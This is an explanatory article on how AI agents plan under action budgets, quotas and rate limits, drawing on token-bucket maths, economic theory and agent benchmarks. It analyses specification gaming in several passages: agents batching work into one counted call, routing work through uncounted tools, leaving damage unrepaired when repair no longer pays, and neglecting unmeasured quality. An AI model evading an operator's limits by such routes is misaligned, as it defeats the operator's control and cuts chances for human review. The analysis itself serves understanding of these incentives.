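# How AI agents behave when they know their action budgets and rate limits

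## What action budgets and rate limits are, and how an agent learns of them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. Nearly every agent works under limits. The company that sells access to the model caps requests per minute, and the operator (the person or firm running the agent) may cap what a task costs or how often the agent searches the web. Many agents receive these limits as they work and can plan around them. Researchers have studied limits on tokens and tool calls much more than limits on speed.

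In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models hard factual questions and two tools, one that queries a search engine and one that fetches the full text of a web page. The model wrote out some reasoning and then a request for a search. The surrounding software ran the search, added one to a counter and put the results into the text that the model read next. In the main experiments each tool had an allowance of 100 calls, and the run ended when the agent gave its answer or when either allowance ran out. Claude Code, a commercial programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on the same cycle of prompt, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

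The run also uses tokens, the units of text that models read and write, each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers bill by the token. The question, the reasoning and every search result must also fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for some older ones. Each additional search therefore uses one call, adds to the bill and leaves less room in the window.

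### Limits that run down and limits that recover

An action budget is a fixed total of tokens, tool calls, steps, money or time that an agent may use on a task, and it does not refill. Liu and colleagues distinguish the budget, which is the most calls the agent may make to each tool, from the cost, which is the token bill plus the price of the calls actually made. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 searches allowed and no running count, made about 14 per question on average and spent about ten cents. A budget that large seldom stops an agent, but it is useful in the rare bad run. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gives two examples from unattended work: a research task that drifts into another hundred page fetches, and a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

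A rate limit caps use per unit of time, and the allowance recovers as time passes. A quota falls between a rate limit and an action budget. It is an allowance for an account or period that the provider restores on a set date. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes both rate limits and quotas for customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. A customer on the lowest standard tier may spend $500 a month, after which the API refuses requests until midnight UTC on the first of the next month. The customer may also send between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, and that allowance refills continuously. An agent that reaches a rate limit may need to wait only a few seconds, and one that reaches a quota may need to wait weeks, but waiting does not restore an action budget.

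Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a common rule called the token bucket. (The "tokens" here are permits and have nothing to do with text.) The bucket holds at most *b* permits and refills at *r* permits per minute. Each call takes one permit out, a call that finds the bucket empty fails or waits, and permits that arrive at a full bucket are lost. In any stretch of *T* minutes, then, an agent can make at most

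*b* + *rT*

calls, a bound that Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives for network traffic. With a capacity of 20 and a refill of 5 per minute, ten minutes allow 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 calls. An agent in a hurry would make 20 at once and then one every twelve seconds.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, proves that the calls made in time *T* cannot exceed *b* + *rT*. It starts with a full bucket of *b* permits and tracks the permits in the bucket plus the calls made so far, minus *rT*. A refill adds equally to the permits and to *rT*, and a call removes one permit and adds one to the calls made, so neither changes the total. The total therefore stays at *b*, or falls below it while a full bucket is overflowing. Since the bucket can't hold fewer than zero permits, the calls made can't exceed *b* + *rT*. Over long periods the burst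 hardly affects the limit. In a day the same bucket passes at most 7,220 calls, of which 7,200 come from the refill. Over short periods the limit depends almost entirely on the capacity, which may be smaller than the published rate suggests. Anthropic warns that it might enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second, in which case a quick burst fails even though the minute's total is far below 60.

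A cruder method counts calls in fixed windows and resets the counter at the start of each. With a limit of *N* calls per minute, an agent can make *N* calls in the last second of one minute and *N* more in the first second of the next without the counter ever exceeding *N*. Appwrite, a maker of software for app developers, gives the example of a limit of 100 per minute, under which 200 requests can arrive within a couple of seconds. A token bucket with capacity 100 and a refill of 100 per minute would allow 103 in two seconds, though it too would allow 200 over a full minute. Engineers can prevent most of the excess at the boundary between windows by carrying over part of the previous window's count. Desgats describes the version used at the internet company Cloudflare in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. If a client made 42 requests in the last full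 minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, three quarters of the earlier minute still lies within the past 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50.

### What a limit stops and what it counts

A hard limit stops the action that would exceed it, while an advisory limit only warns or records. In practice, even hard limits can be exceeded slightly. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap for agents that run on the company's servers. The platform checks the running total before each request to the model and lets a request already under way finish, so a session with a cap of 50 cents can end at 53. The session then pauses with its files and history intact, and resumes if the operator raises the cap. *Budget*, from the software company Docker, documents a similar feature for agents that run on Docker's tools, with ceilings in dollars,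 tokens or working time. This feature also checks only between turns, but its stop is final, and the user has to edit a configuration file to allow more.

A limit often counts something other than what the operator cares about. For example, requests per minute are a poor measure of work when one request can carry a batch. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 model requests in a single batch. A cap on submissions alone would do little, so the company also caps how many batched requests may wait in the queue. Similarly, an agent's single call to a command-line tool can run a script that edits one file or a thousand. Token limits can also undercount work, because Anthropic's per-minute limits on input exclude text that the system has recently stored and can reuse. A customer with a limit of two million tokens per minute and 80 percent reuse can process ten million.

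Total spending can also exceed the cap on any one account. When an operator schedules an agent to run repeatedly, Anthropic applies the session cap to each run separately, so a $20 cap on a daily job permits about $600 a month. Splitting the work among several agents, each with its own allowance, also multiplies the total. Docker avoids this by making all the agents in a run share one budget, because with separate allowances a run could spend *N* times the ceiling by starting *N* helpers. Rate limits multiply too, so three accounts, each with the bucket described above, allow 210 calls in ten minutes, while one allows 70.

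A metered tool is one whose use counts against a budget, quota or bill. An agent may have both metered and unmetered tools. Under Anthropic's session cap, each web search incurs a charge, but fetching a page adds only the cost of the page's tokens. Docker's dollar limit doesn't count the use of any model for which the software has no price, such as one running on the user's own machine. The software shows a warning instead.

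### How the figure reaches the agent

Budget disclosure means telling the agent its limit, either once at the start or as a running count of what remains. The simplest way is to put the limit in the agent's instructions. It can also go in a tool's description. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, in June 2026 the company began stating its code-running tool's 90-second limit in the description the model reads, so that the model could budget long computations.

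A running count keeps the agent informed of its remaining budget. In one arm of their experiments, Liu and colleagues added a short block after every tool response listing the calls used and remaining for each tool, and accuracy rose. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of a program that coordinates several agents, shows a more detailed count. One line of text gives the tokens left (18,420 of 64,000 in the sample), a dollar figure, and the step number out of 30. By default, when a fifth or less of the budget remains, the program gives the agent one final turn in which it can save its work and write a summary.

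Other agents learn of a limit by hitting it. A request above Anthropic's rate limit returns an error that identifies the limit and usually gives the number of seconds to wait. A request above the monthly spending cap returns the same error code but doesn't give a waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes. Software that confuses the two can keep retrying for days. An agent might also look up its limits. Anthropic reports the remaining allowance in the header of each response, charts usage on a web page, and since April 2026 has let administrators query their configured limits programmatically.

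But most of this information goes to the software around the model, and the model receives only what that software passes on. Anthropic's programming libraries retry some failed requests automatically, so a rate limit can slow an agent for minutes with no sign of this in the text the agent reads. This is probably one reason there is less evidence about rate limits than about budgets.

An agent that isn't told its budget can still act on a guess from training, which may be badly wrong. Practitioners informally use "context anxiety" to describe a model that hurries or gives up because it misjudges how many tokens it has left and acts as if it were running short. The term refers to behaviour, not feelings. Budget estimation, by contrast, is the agent's own forecast of how much more it needs to finish. Papers use "budget awareness" for both disclosure and estimation, but an agent can know exactly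 how much of its budget remains and still have a poor idea of how much the rest of the job will take.

### Anthropic's task budgets

The most fully documented running count in a commercial product is a feature that Anthropic released for testing in April 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced in September 2025, tracked its available tokens, and the API reported to it after each tool call how much of the context window was left. Later models such as Opus 4.7 do not receive that number, which was a property of the model. Instead, the operator can give them a figure it chooses.

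Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a system in which the operator sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, covering the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text in response to one user message. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation and update it as the model works. In the document's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a body of code for security problems. It uses 5,000 for reasoning and a first tool call, leaving 95,000. The result of that call takes 2,800 and the next step 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second result of 1,200 and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000. The software resends the whole conversation with each request, but each piece of text counts against the budget only once.

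Anthropic calls the limit "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting cuts off the output of any single request, and Anthropic recommends using both. Each new message from the user starts a new budget, so an agent that stops and reports back can get one from a reply as short as "Continue." For now, though, the countdown still subtracts earlier text that remains in the context window.

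The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Task budgets* adds that the model receives the countdown, but the API does not return the remaining figure to the operator, who has to add up the usage separately. It also warns that if a budget is far too small for the job, the model may decline the job, reduce its scope or stop early. As of late November, the feature was still in beta and Claude Code did not support it.

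### Four responses to a known limit

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal or rule while defeating its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the target is a training or test score. For example, suppose an operator limits an agent to ten calls, intending to allow at most ten edits. The agent games the limit if it uses one call to run a script that makes a hundred edits.

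The script is an example of batching, which means putting several actions into one counted call. Batching is harmless, and often welcome, when the operator only wants fewer calls. An agent may also move risky steps, meaning actions that could fail or do damage, to earlier or later in the run because of how much budget will remain afterwards. In a workaround, the agent continues the task by a route that the limit does not count, even though the operator meant the limit to stop or slow the work. Researchers have run few controlled tests of whether agents do this strategically. An agent can also ask for more budget, which leaves the decision with the operator but requires the agent to notice in time that it will run short.

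## How a known limit changes the best plan

Suppose an agent plans perfectly. It knows what every action costs, estimates well how much each one helps, and has no aim except to finish its task. What it should do under a limit is then a matter of arithmetic, and the result is a standard for judging real agents. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, set up the problem for an agent that buys information from tools with different prices. A judge scores the final answer between 0 and 1, and a run that costs more than the budget scores zero however good the answer is. The agent has to choose the plan that

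maximises expected success, subject to total cost ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget in calls, tokens or dollars.

### The value of one more call

Write *V*(*B*) for the highest expected success that any plan can reach with budget *B*. The shadow price of the budget, λ, is the value of one more unit:

λ = *V*(*B* + 1) − *V*(*B*).

The value λ measures what the agent gives up elsewhere when it spends one unit of its budget on a particular task. Suppose an agent must answer two questions. Successive searches on the first raise the chance of a correct answer by 40, 20, 10 and 5 percentage points, and those on the second raise it by 30, 15, 8 and 4. Further searches add nothing. With four searches, the best plan takes the four largest gains (40, 30, 20 and 15). A fifth search would add 10 points, so λ is 10. With six searches λ falls to 5, and with eight or more it is zero.

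An action is worth taking when

gain > λ × counted cost,

because the units it uses would otherwise have earned λ each. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, derive the rule for a fixed supply of tokens shared among many questions. If *φᵢ*(*tᵢ*) is the expected benefit of spending *tᵢ* tokens on question *i*, they maximise

Σ *φᵢ*(*tᵢ*) − λ(Σ *tᵢ* − *B*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *φᵢ*′(*tᵢ*) = λ for every question that receives any tokens. The last token spent on each of these questions must bring the same gain, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving a token from one question to another.

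An agent with a limited token budget should skip some questions. Wan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy stays near zero until its reasoning reaches a certain length, then rises quickly and levels off. The agent must also count the tokens used before accuracy rises, so it should attempt a question only if the total benefit exceeds λ, the benefit of one token spent elsewhere, times all the tokens used. Suppose a hard problem takes 6,000 tokens to reach an even chance of success. If every 1,000 tokens spent elsewhere would add 10 points, the attempt gives up 60 points to gain 50, and the agent should skip it. If the budget is larger and every 1,000 tokens elsewhere would add only 5 points, the agent should try. When tokens were scarce, this rule achieved up to three times the accuracy of an equal split, though a separate program divided the tokens and the model only answered the questions.

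When a limit doesn't bind, its shadow price, λ, is zero and the best plan is the same as with no limit. *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on agents that spend a budget on keeping their stored notes up to date, proves that the order of spending doesn't matter in this case, because the budget covers every action worth taking. So an agent that learns of a limit far above its needs should keep the same plan. In the experiments described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 of its 100 searches. If a fifteenth would have added nothing, λ was zero, and hurrying because of the cap would have been a mistake.

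A single price per call works less well when calls depend on one another. Liu, Tian and colleagues point out that the value of a tool call lies mostly in what it makes possible next. A search that finds the name of the right database may not answer the question, but the next call is useless without it. A planner therefore has to compare whole sequences of actions and allow for retries. If a call costs *c* and returns something usable with probability *ρ*, repeating it until it works costs *c*/*ρ* on average, so a $2 call that works 40 percent of the time costs an average of $5 per usable result. Their planning software adds up these adjusted costs over the rest of the agent's plan and rejects a step if the total exceeds the money left.

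The best next step also depends on how much budget remains. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that uses the remaining budget to choose which line of inquiry to extend. The program scores each line, raises the score to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the budget remaining, and picks each line with probability proportional to the result. With two lines scored 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the better one two thirds of the time at the start and 94 percent of the time when a quarter of the budget is left. Exploring makes sense early because the agent still has enough budget left to use what it finds.

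### Costs that the limit leaves out

The rule includes only the resource that the limit counts. An action may also take an hour, tire a reviewer or run up a bill on another account, and a planner that aims only at success will ignore these effects. Under Docker's dollar limit, for example, a planner short of dollars would send work to an unpriced model even if the job took ten times as long. If a route uses none of the counted resource, any gain justifies it. An agent can choose a route that uses less of the budget without wanting to evade the limit, and the calculation is the same whether the operator welcomes that route or meant to block it.

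Batching follows from the same rule. Suppose an agent has 10 calls left and 40 equally useful files to read. At one file per call it can read only 10, so it needs to read at least four per call to cover them all. Larger batches help only if the agent has another use for the calls it saves. At five files per call, it would finish in eight calls and have two left for edits.

If a person reviews each call before the next one starts, reading the 40 files one at a time gives the reviewer 40 chances to step in, while the batched plan gives 10. Reading files is fairly harmless, but batching also leaves fewer chances to step in when the agent is deleting files or sending messages. If the first action in a batch of four is a mistake, the agent may take three more before anyone looks. The agent also has to choose all four files before it has seen the first, so it can't use what it learns from one to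 choose the next.

A second limit can weaken the incentive to batch reads. When an agent has separate budgets for calls and tokens, an action is worth taking if its gain exceeds λ(calls) × calls + λ(tokens) × tokens, where each λ is the gain the agent could get from one more unit of that budget. Reading four files in one call saves three calls but hardly any tokens, since the agent still reads the same text. If an operator limits only tokens, the agent has little reason to batch its reads.

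### When a risky shortcut is worth trying

A budget also affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways. The safe path takes 10 calls and always works. A shortcut takes 2 calls, works half the time, and can be tried only once. If it fails, the agent needs 3 calls to repair the damage before it can start the safe path. The agent should choose the plan most likely to succeed and, if two plans are equally likely to succeed, the one that uses fewer calls.

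With 15 calls, the agent should try the shortcut first. If the shortcut fails, the agent has used 2 calls and the repair takes 3 more, which leaves exactly the 10 it needs for the safe path. The agent is certain to succeed, and the expected number of calls is ½ × 2 + ½ × 15 = 8.5, compared with 10 for the safe path alone.

With 12 calls, a failed shortcut and its repair leave only 7, too few for the safe path. Trying the shortcut first now succeeds half the time, while the safe path still always works, so the agent should take the safe path. With 8 calls, the agent can't finish the safe path, so the shortcut is its only chance of success.

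| Calls available | Safe path | Shortcut first | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | ½ | Shortcut |
| 12 | 1 | ½ | Safe path |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | Shortcut first, to save calls |
| Unknown: 8, 12 or 15 | ⅔ | ⅔ | Either |

The last row describes an agent that knows only that the three budgets are equally likely. The safe path succeeds with 12 or 15 calls and fails with 8, so its probability of success is 2/3. Trying the shortcut first gives (½ + ½ + 1)/3, which is also 2/3. An agent that learns its budget before starting can choose the best plan for that budget, and it succeeds with probability (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. Knowing the budget therefore adds 1/6 to the probability of success.

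Knowing the budget can make the agent bolder or more cautious, depending on what it would have done otherwise. An agent that would have taken the safe path tries the risky shortcut if it learns that it has 8 calls, while one that would have tried the shortcut takes the safe path if it learns that it has 12. Risk-taking also doesn't rise or fall steadily with the budget. The agent tries the shortcut at 8 calls because the safe path needs more than that, and at 15 because it would still have enough calls for the safe path if the shortcut failed. The shadow price of a call is uneven too. At 9 calls, one more raises the chance of success from ½ to 1, so it would be well worth asking the operator for a small extension, but from 10 calls upward an extra call adds nothing.

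So far the only downside of a failed shortcut has been the calls used for the repair. With 8 calls, a failed shortcut leaves 6, enough for the repair but not for the safe path. Repairing the damage can't lead to success, so a planner that aims only to succeed has no reason to do it and may leave the damage. An agent that didn't know its budget would repair the damage, because it might have 15 calls and still be able to finish. In this case, telling the agent its budget raises its average success but removes its reason to clean up.

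The operator can change the best plan by counting the harm a failed shortcut does. Let *D* be that harm, in units where finishing the task is worth 1. With 8 calls, gambling has an expected value of ½ − *D*/2, so the agent should gamble only if *D* is less than 1 and otherwise stop and report. With 15 calls, the shortcut saves 1.5 calls on average and does *D*/2 of expected damage. Taking the safe path doesn't lower the chance of success, so even modest harm can outweigh the saving.

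*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves more general results for a different kind of budget. In its model, good outcomes add to the budget, bad ones reduce it, and the agent must stop when it reaches zero. An agent with plenty of budget chooses the action with the best average result. An agent with little budget plays safe if many rounds remain, because it would lose all of them by running out, and gambles if few remain.

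An agent with little budget left can gamble because its losses can't exceed what remains. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an assistant has 10 points of a user's patience remaining and one more answer to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, an average gain of 4.5. But if the conversation ends at zero, either loss is limited to 10 points, so the averages become 8 and 9 and the assistant gives the detailed answer, which is worse for the user. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice. The researchers conclude that the designer has to reward a safer alternative instead, and they show that this can work only if some available action cannot lead to the bad outcome. An operator who subtracts harm from an agent's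 remaining budget would have the same problem, because any part of the penalty beyond that budget has no effect.

### Allowances that expire

An agent whose allowance expires at a set time has a reason to use it before then. Early on, it also has a reason to hold some back, because a better use might come up later. In the last hours, no other uses can come up, so any action with a positive benefit looks worthwhile.

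Liebman and Mahoney studied expiring budgets in the United States government in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2013). Most agencies there must commit their discretionary money by the end of the fiscal year or return it. In the paper's model, an agency spends over two periods. It doesn't know in the first how valuable spending will be in the second, and each extra dollar within a period does less good than the last. The agency saves some money in the first period as a precaution and spends everything left in the second, so late spending is higher on average and of lower quality.

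Records of 14.6 million purchases from 2004 to 2009 fit the prediction. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7 percent of spending, 4.9 times the average of the other weeks. Among 686 large information technology projects, those begun in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. The Department of Justice, which may carry unused technology money into the next year, had no such rush and no drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney caution that this evidence on quality comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. They estimate that letting agencies keep unspent money would be worth up to 13 percent of their budgets, and that a three-month extension would bring almost three quarters of that gain. Their published version in the *American Economic Review*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017), reports the same spike.

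An agent with a monthly quota faces the same incentive on the last day of the month. An action budget for a single task also expires, in effect, when the task ends. The agent in the example with 15 calls preferred the shortcut only because it saved calls. If unused calls are worth nothing, the agent has no reason to save them and might as well spend the rest on further checks, which may or may not be useful. The comparison with government is imperfect because an agency that leaves money unspent may receive less next year, while an agent that handles one task and keeps no memory of it has no reason to protect a future budget.

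Under a rate limit, an agent can waste calls by waiting. A full token bucket has no room for another permit, so a call made then doesn't reduce the number available later. The bucket in the earlier example takes four minutes to fill from empty, and each further minute of waiting wastes 5 calls. An agent with plenty of minor work should therefore start it before the bucket fills, whereas under an action budget it would put that work last or drop it. This conclusion is only derived from how token buckets work, because experiments on how agents plan under rate limits are scarce.

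### Effort that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure results. In its model, a worker divides attention between tasks, some of which the employer can measure. The main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

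In a second example, a homeowner hires a contractor who can attend to punctuality, which is measurable, and to care and courtesy, which are not. Pay is *αx* + *β*, where *x* is measured punctuality, *α* the bonus rate and *β* a fixed sum. The contractor is willing to do some amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided. If *α* is zero, the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. If *α* is even slightly positive, only punctuality raises the contractor's pay, so the contractor gives it all their attention. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus.

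A binding budget works like a bonus of λ for each unit of the counted resource the agent saves. The agent therefore shifts its resource use from what the limit measures to what it doesn't, such as by replacing counted calls with an uncounted script. A test of success instead shifts effort toward the qualities it measures and away from those it doesn't, as with the teachers. The two incentives can reinforce each other. For example, a coding agent that has few calls left and is judged by a set of tests gains nothing by spending a call on documentation the tests don't cover.

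Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They assume that a trained agent's behaviour is directed partly at the measured score and partly at what the designer wants. They prove that such an agent never puts more effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, and usually puts in less. For example, suppose a measured and an unmeasured quality matter equally to the designer, the agent gives equal weight to the score and the designer's aims, and the benefit of effort grows with its square root. The agent then gives the unmeasured quality half as much weight as the measured one. The best effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so an agent with 10,000 tokens uses 2,000 on the unmeasured quality, while the designer would have it use 5,000.

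A smaller budget leaves the split in this case at 80 to 20, but with 1,000 tokens, only 200 go to the unmeasured quality, which may be too few for a useful check. Other assumptions can lead to much worse results. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent with limited resources, pursuing a goal that omits some of what its user values, can make the user's overall benefit arbitrarily low.

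Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the employer can remedy this by weakening the incentive on the measured task or by restricting the competing activities directly. For an agent, that could mean setting a looser budget, or closing the uncounted route instead of trying to count actions taken through it.

### Do agents plan like this?

All of these results assume a competent planner. Economists often defend such assumptions by saying that people need only behave as if they were maximising something, and Wang and Huang make the same argument for AI agents. They also propose applying a test that economists use on shoppers. If an agent picks allocation X when Y was also within its budget, it should not elsewhere pick Y when X would have used less of the budget, and the same must hold along any chain of such choices. An agent that passes behaves as if it had a stable objective, though perhaps not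 the one its operator intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers several experiments of this type, in which language models looked rational in some narrow settings and fragile in others.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one visible budget for the whole set. The budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the same model used on such sets without a limit. In some runs the model could only write an answer, under a token budget. In others it worked as an agent with tools, under an action budget, and received a running count. The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately at several budget levels. From these runs they calculated what the best division of the shared budget would achieve, and compared that with what the model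 achieved on its own.

In the 72 reported comparisons, which covered six models, the calculated division beat the model in 71 and tied in the other. The gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent on mathematics under the tight budget, matched the best division at 4.46 problems out of six. GPT-5.5, working under the same conditions on abstract reasoning, solved 1.80 when the best division would have given 4.92.

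The comparison is harsh because the calculation used results from separate attempts at each problem, which no agent has in advance. It also picked the best levels from only five runs each, which favours lucky results. Other findings are harder to dismiss. Without tools and under the looser budget, an equal split also beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts), though this calculation also drew on successful earlier attempts. The researchers shuffled the problems without regard to difficulty, yet accuracy was lower on the last problem than on the first in every series without tools. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of the output that the researchers could assign to a problem, compared with about 17 percent for an even share. The models divided their output partly by the order in which the problems appeared, whereas a good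 planner would divide it by how much it helps on each problem.

Among the agents with tools, four of the six models revised their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5 to 63.4 percent of runs, and the other two, GPT-5.5 and Hy-3, never did. When Wang and colleagues required agents to look at every problem before spending a second counted step on any one, all three models they tried solved more programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 to 4.10. Because an agent can follow this rule without advance knowledge, the improvement is better evidence of poor planning than the gap to the calculated optimum. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, however, the rule lowered the score in four of the six cases (three models in two subjects) and raised it in the other two.

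Liu, Tian and colleagues found that strong models spending money on tools often went over a hard budget even when they received an update after each call, mainly because they kept retrying and exploring without result. More advanced reasoning models stayed within the budget more often, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than they could have.

There is less evidence on risk. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five models on a simple game and apparently reported one answer per model and condition. The player starts with $1 and in each round takes either a sure $1 or an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game ends if the money runs out. The best first move is to gamble when there are three rounds, which gives an expected final total of $6.88 against $6.50 for taking the dollar, and to take the dollar when there are ten. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude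 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, made the right choice in both games. But they took the dollar in the short game when the researchers told them to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, took the dollar in every game they played.

Those choices fit the theory, but the reasoning behind them was less consistent. In the ten-round game, Gemini counted a loss in the final round as a full $10, although the player could lose only the money in hand. The same calculation would have led it to take the dollar in the three-round game as well, but there it accounted for the limit on losses. Its correct answer in the ten-round game is therefore weak evidence of planning.

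Larger studies of risk haven't filled this gap. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models pairs of bets and found that in many cases they valued the stakes in proportion to their size, which is close to the risk-neutral planner assumed here. It leaves open whether these attitudes predict reward hacking. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), greater risk pressure generally made models more cautious, and Gemini hardly reacted to limits on its own resources. A good planner would sometimes take more risk in these conditions. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six older or smaller models on gambles that all lose money on average. Models without a goal mostly chose the least variable gamble, while models with a goal chose the most variable one about 40 percent of the time. Gambling can be sensible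 when safe choices can't reach a fixed target, as with 8 calls, but these models also changed their own targets much more often when they had a goal, which a planner with a fixed aim would not do.

Part of the trouble seems to be turning estimates into a plan. In *ZEBRA* (2026), a language model estimated how much each phase of a programming job (planning, dividing up the work, writing the code and refining it) would benefit from more money, and a conventional optimiser used these estimates to divide the budget. On 150 programming problems at three budget levels, this method did better on every overall measure than letting a language model divide the money itself, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank.

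## How agents spread their spending when they can see the budget

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of a running count, using the web-search agents described earlier. The questions came from BrowseComp (1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer), a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, and 200 items from Humanity's Last Exam that require a search. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which Google and Anthropic have since replaced with newer ones.

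The agent could send several queries in one request, but each query counted separately toward its search budget. The table gives averages per BrowseComp question for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Running count | Limit per tool | Searches | Pages read | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
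| Yes | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

When the agent couldn't see how many searches it had left, it made about 14 per question, whether the limit was 30 or 100. That alone isn't bad planning, because the agent lacked the information to plan with and reached 30 searches on only 9 percent of the questions. It usually stopped because it had a plausible answer or thought it was stuck.

With the count and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no count, and each question cost 31 percent less because the limit was lower. When the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent spent 31 percent more with the count than without it. The count led it to use more of its small allowance, especially for reading. It made slightly more searches, read nearly twice as many pages and gained 2.5 points of accuracy.

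With a limit of 100, the count raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 points. The gains were much larger on a programming test, where the limit interrupted more of the work. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask for repairs to real software. With a limit of 50 tool calls per task, it solved 36.8 percent without the count and 55.4 percent with it, using about 46 calls either way. With a limit of 70, the gain shrank from 18.6 points to 7. An agent that knows it is near the limit can finish its repair before being cut off, which would explain why the gain was so large and why it shrank when the limit rose.

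### How BATS changes course as the budget falls

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called Budget Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS). Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a question in the hope of a better answer. The agent begins by sorting the question's clues into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which are useful mainly for checking a candidate. It searches on the broad clues first, because starting from a narrow detail can use up the budget without finding a candidate.

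The agent keeps its plan as a branching checklist. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done and records how many queries and pages the step used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them. As the remaining budget falls, the agent adjusts how many branches to open and how deeply to check each one.

When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against every condition in the question and look at the remaining budget. If the answer meets every condition, the model accepts it. The agent continues on the same path if a few conditions remain unchecked, the approach looks sound, and there is enough budget. It changes direction if it finds a basic flaw, if its searches keep failing, or if too little budget remains to make the current plan work. A short summary of what it learned then replaces the full record of the attempt.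 Even after accepting an answer, the agent uses the remaining budget to start a new attempt. When either of its budgets runs out, a model picks the best of the accepted answers.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions, compared with 12.6 percent for the plain agent. Adding the count and its advice raised accuracy to 14.6 percent. The planning and checking modules then raised it to 18.7 percent when the agent stopped at its first accepted answer, and using the leftover budget for further attempts added the last 5.9 points. With those attempts included, BATS made about 87 searches per question and cost $1.10, eleven times as much as the plain agent.

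For a fairer comparison at equal budgets, Liu and colleagues let the plain agent answer repeatedly until its budget ran out, then took its most common answer. BATS still did better at every budget they tried. On the Chinese questions, BATS passed 37 percent accuracy at about $0.23 per question, while the plain agent needed more than $0.50 to come close.

Li and colleagues object that BATS leaves the model to regulate itself and reviews only whole attempts, so an agent can use much of its budget on a dead end before any review. Their own search program, described earlier, chooses the next move from outside the model after every step, going deeper if the step helped and trying a different line if it added nothing. It tracks both tool calls and tokens and goes by whichever is closer to running out. With a small budget, this method beat repeated independent attempts that had four times the resources.

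### The number and the advice around it

Liu and colleagues also told agents that received the running count how to use it. Agents with at least 70 percent of their budget left were to send three to five varied queries at once and read up to three pages. Between 30 and 70 percent, they were to send two or three more precise queries, and between 10 and 30 percent, just one. The general description of the count also includes the line "Make the best use of the available resources."

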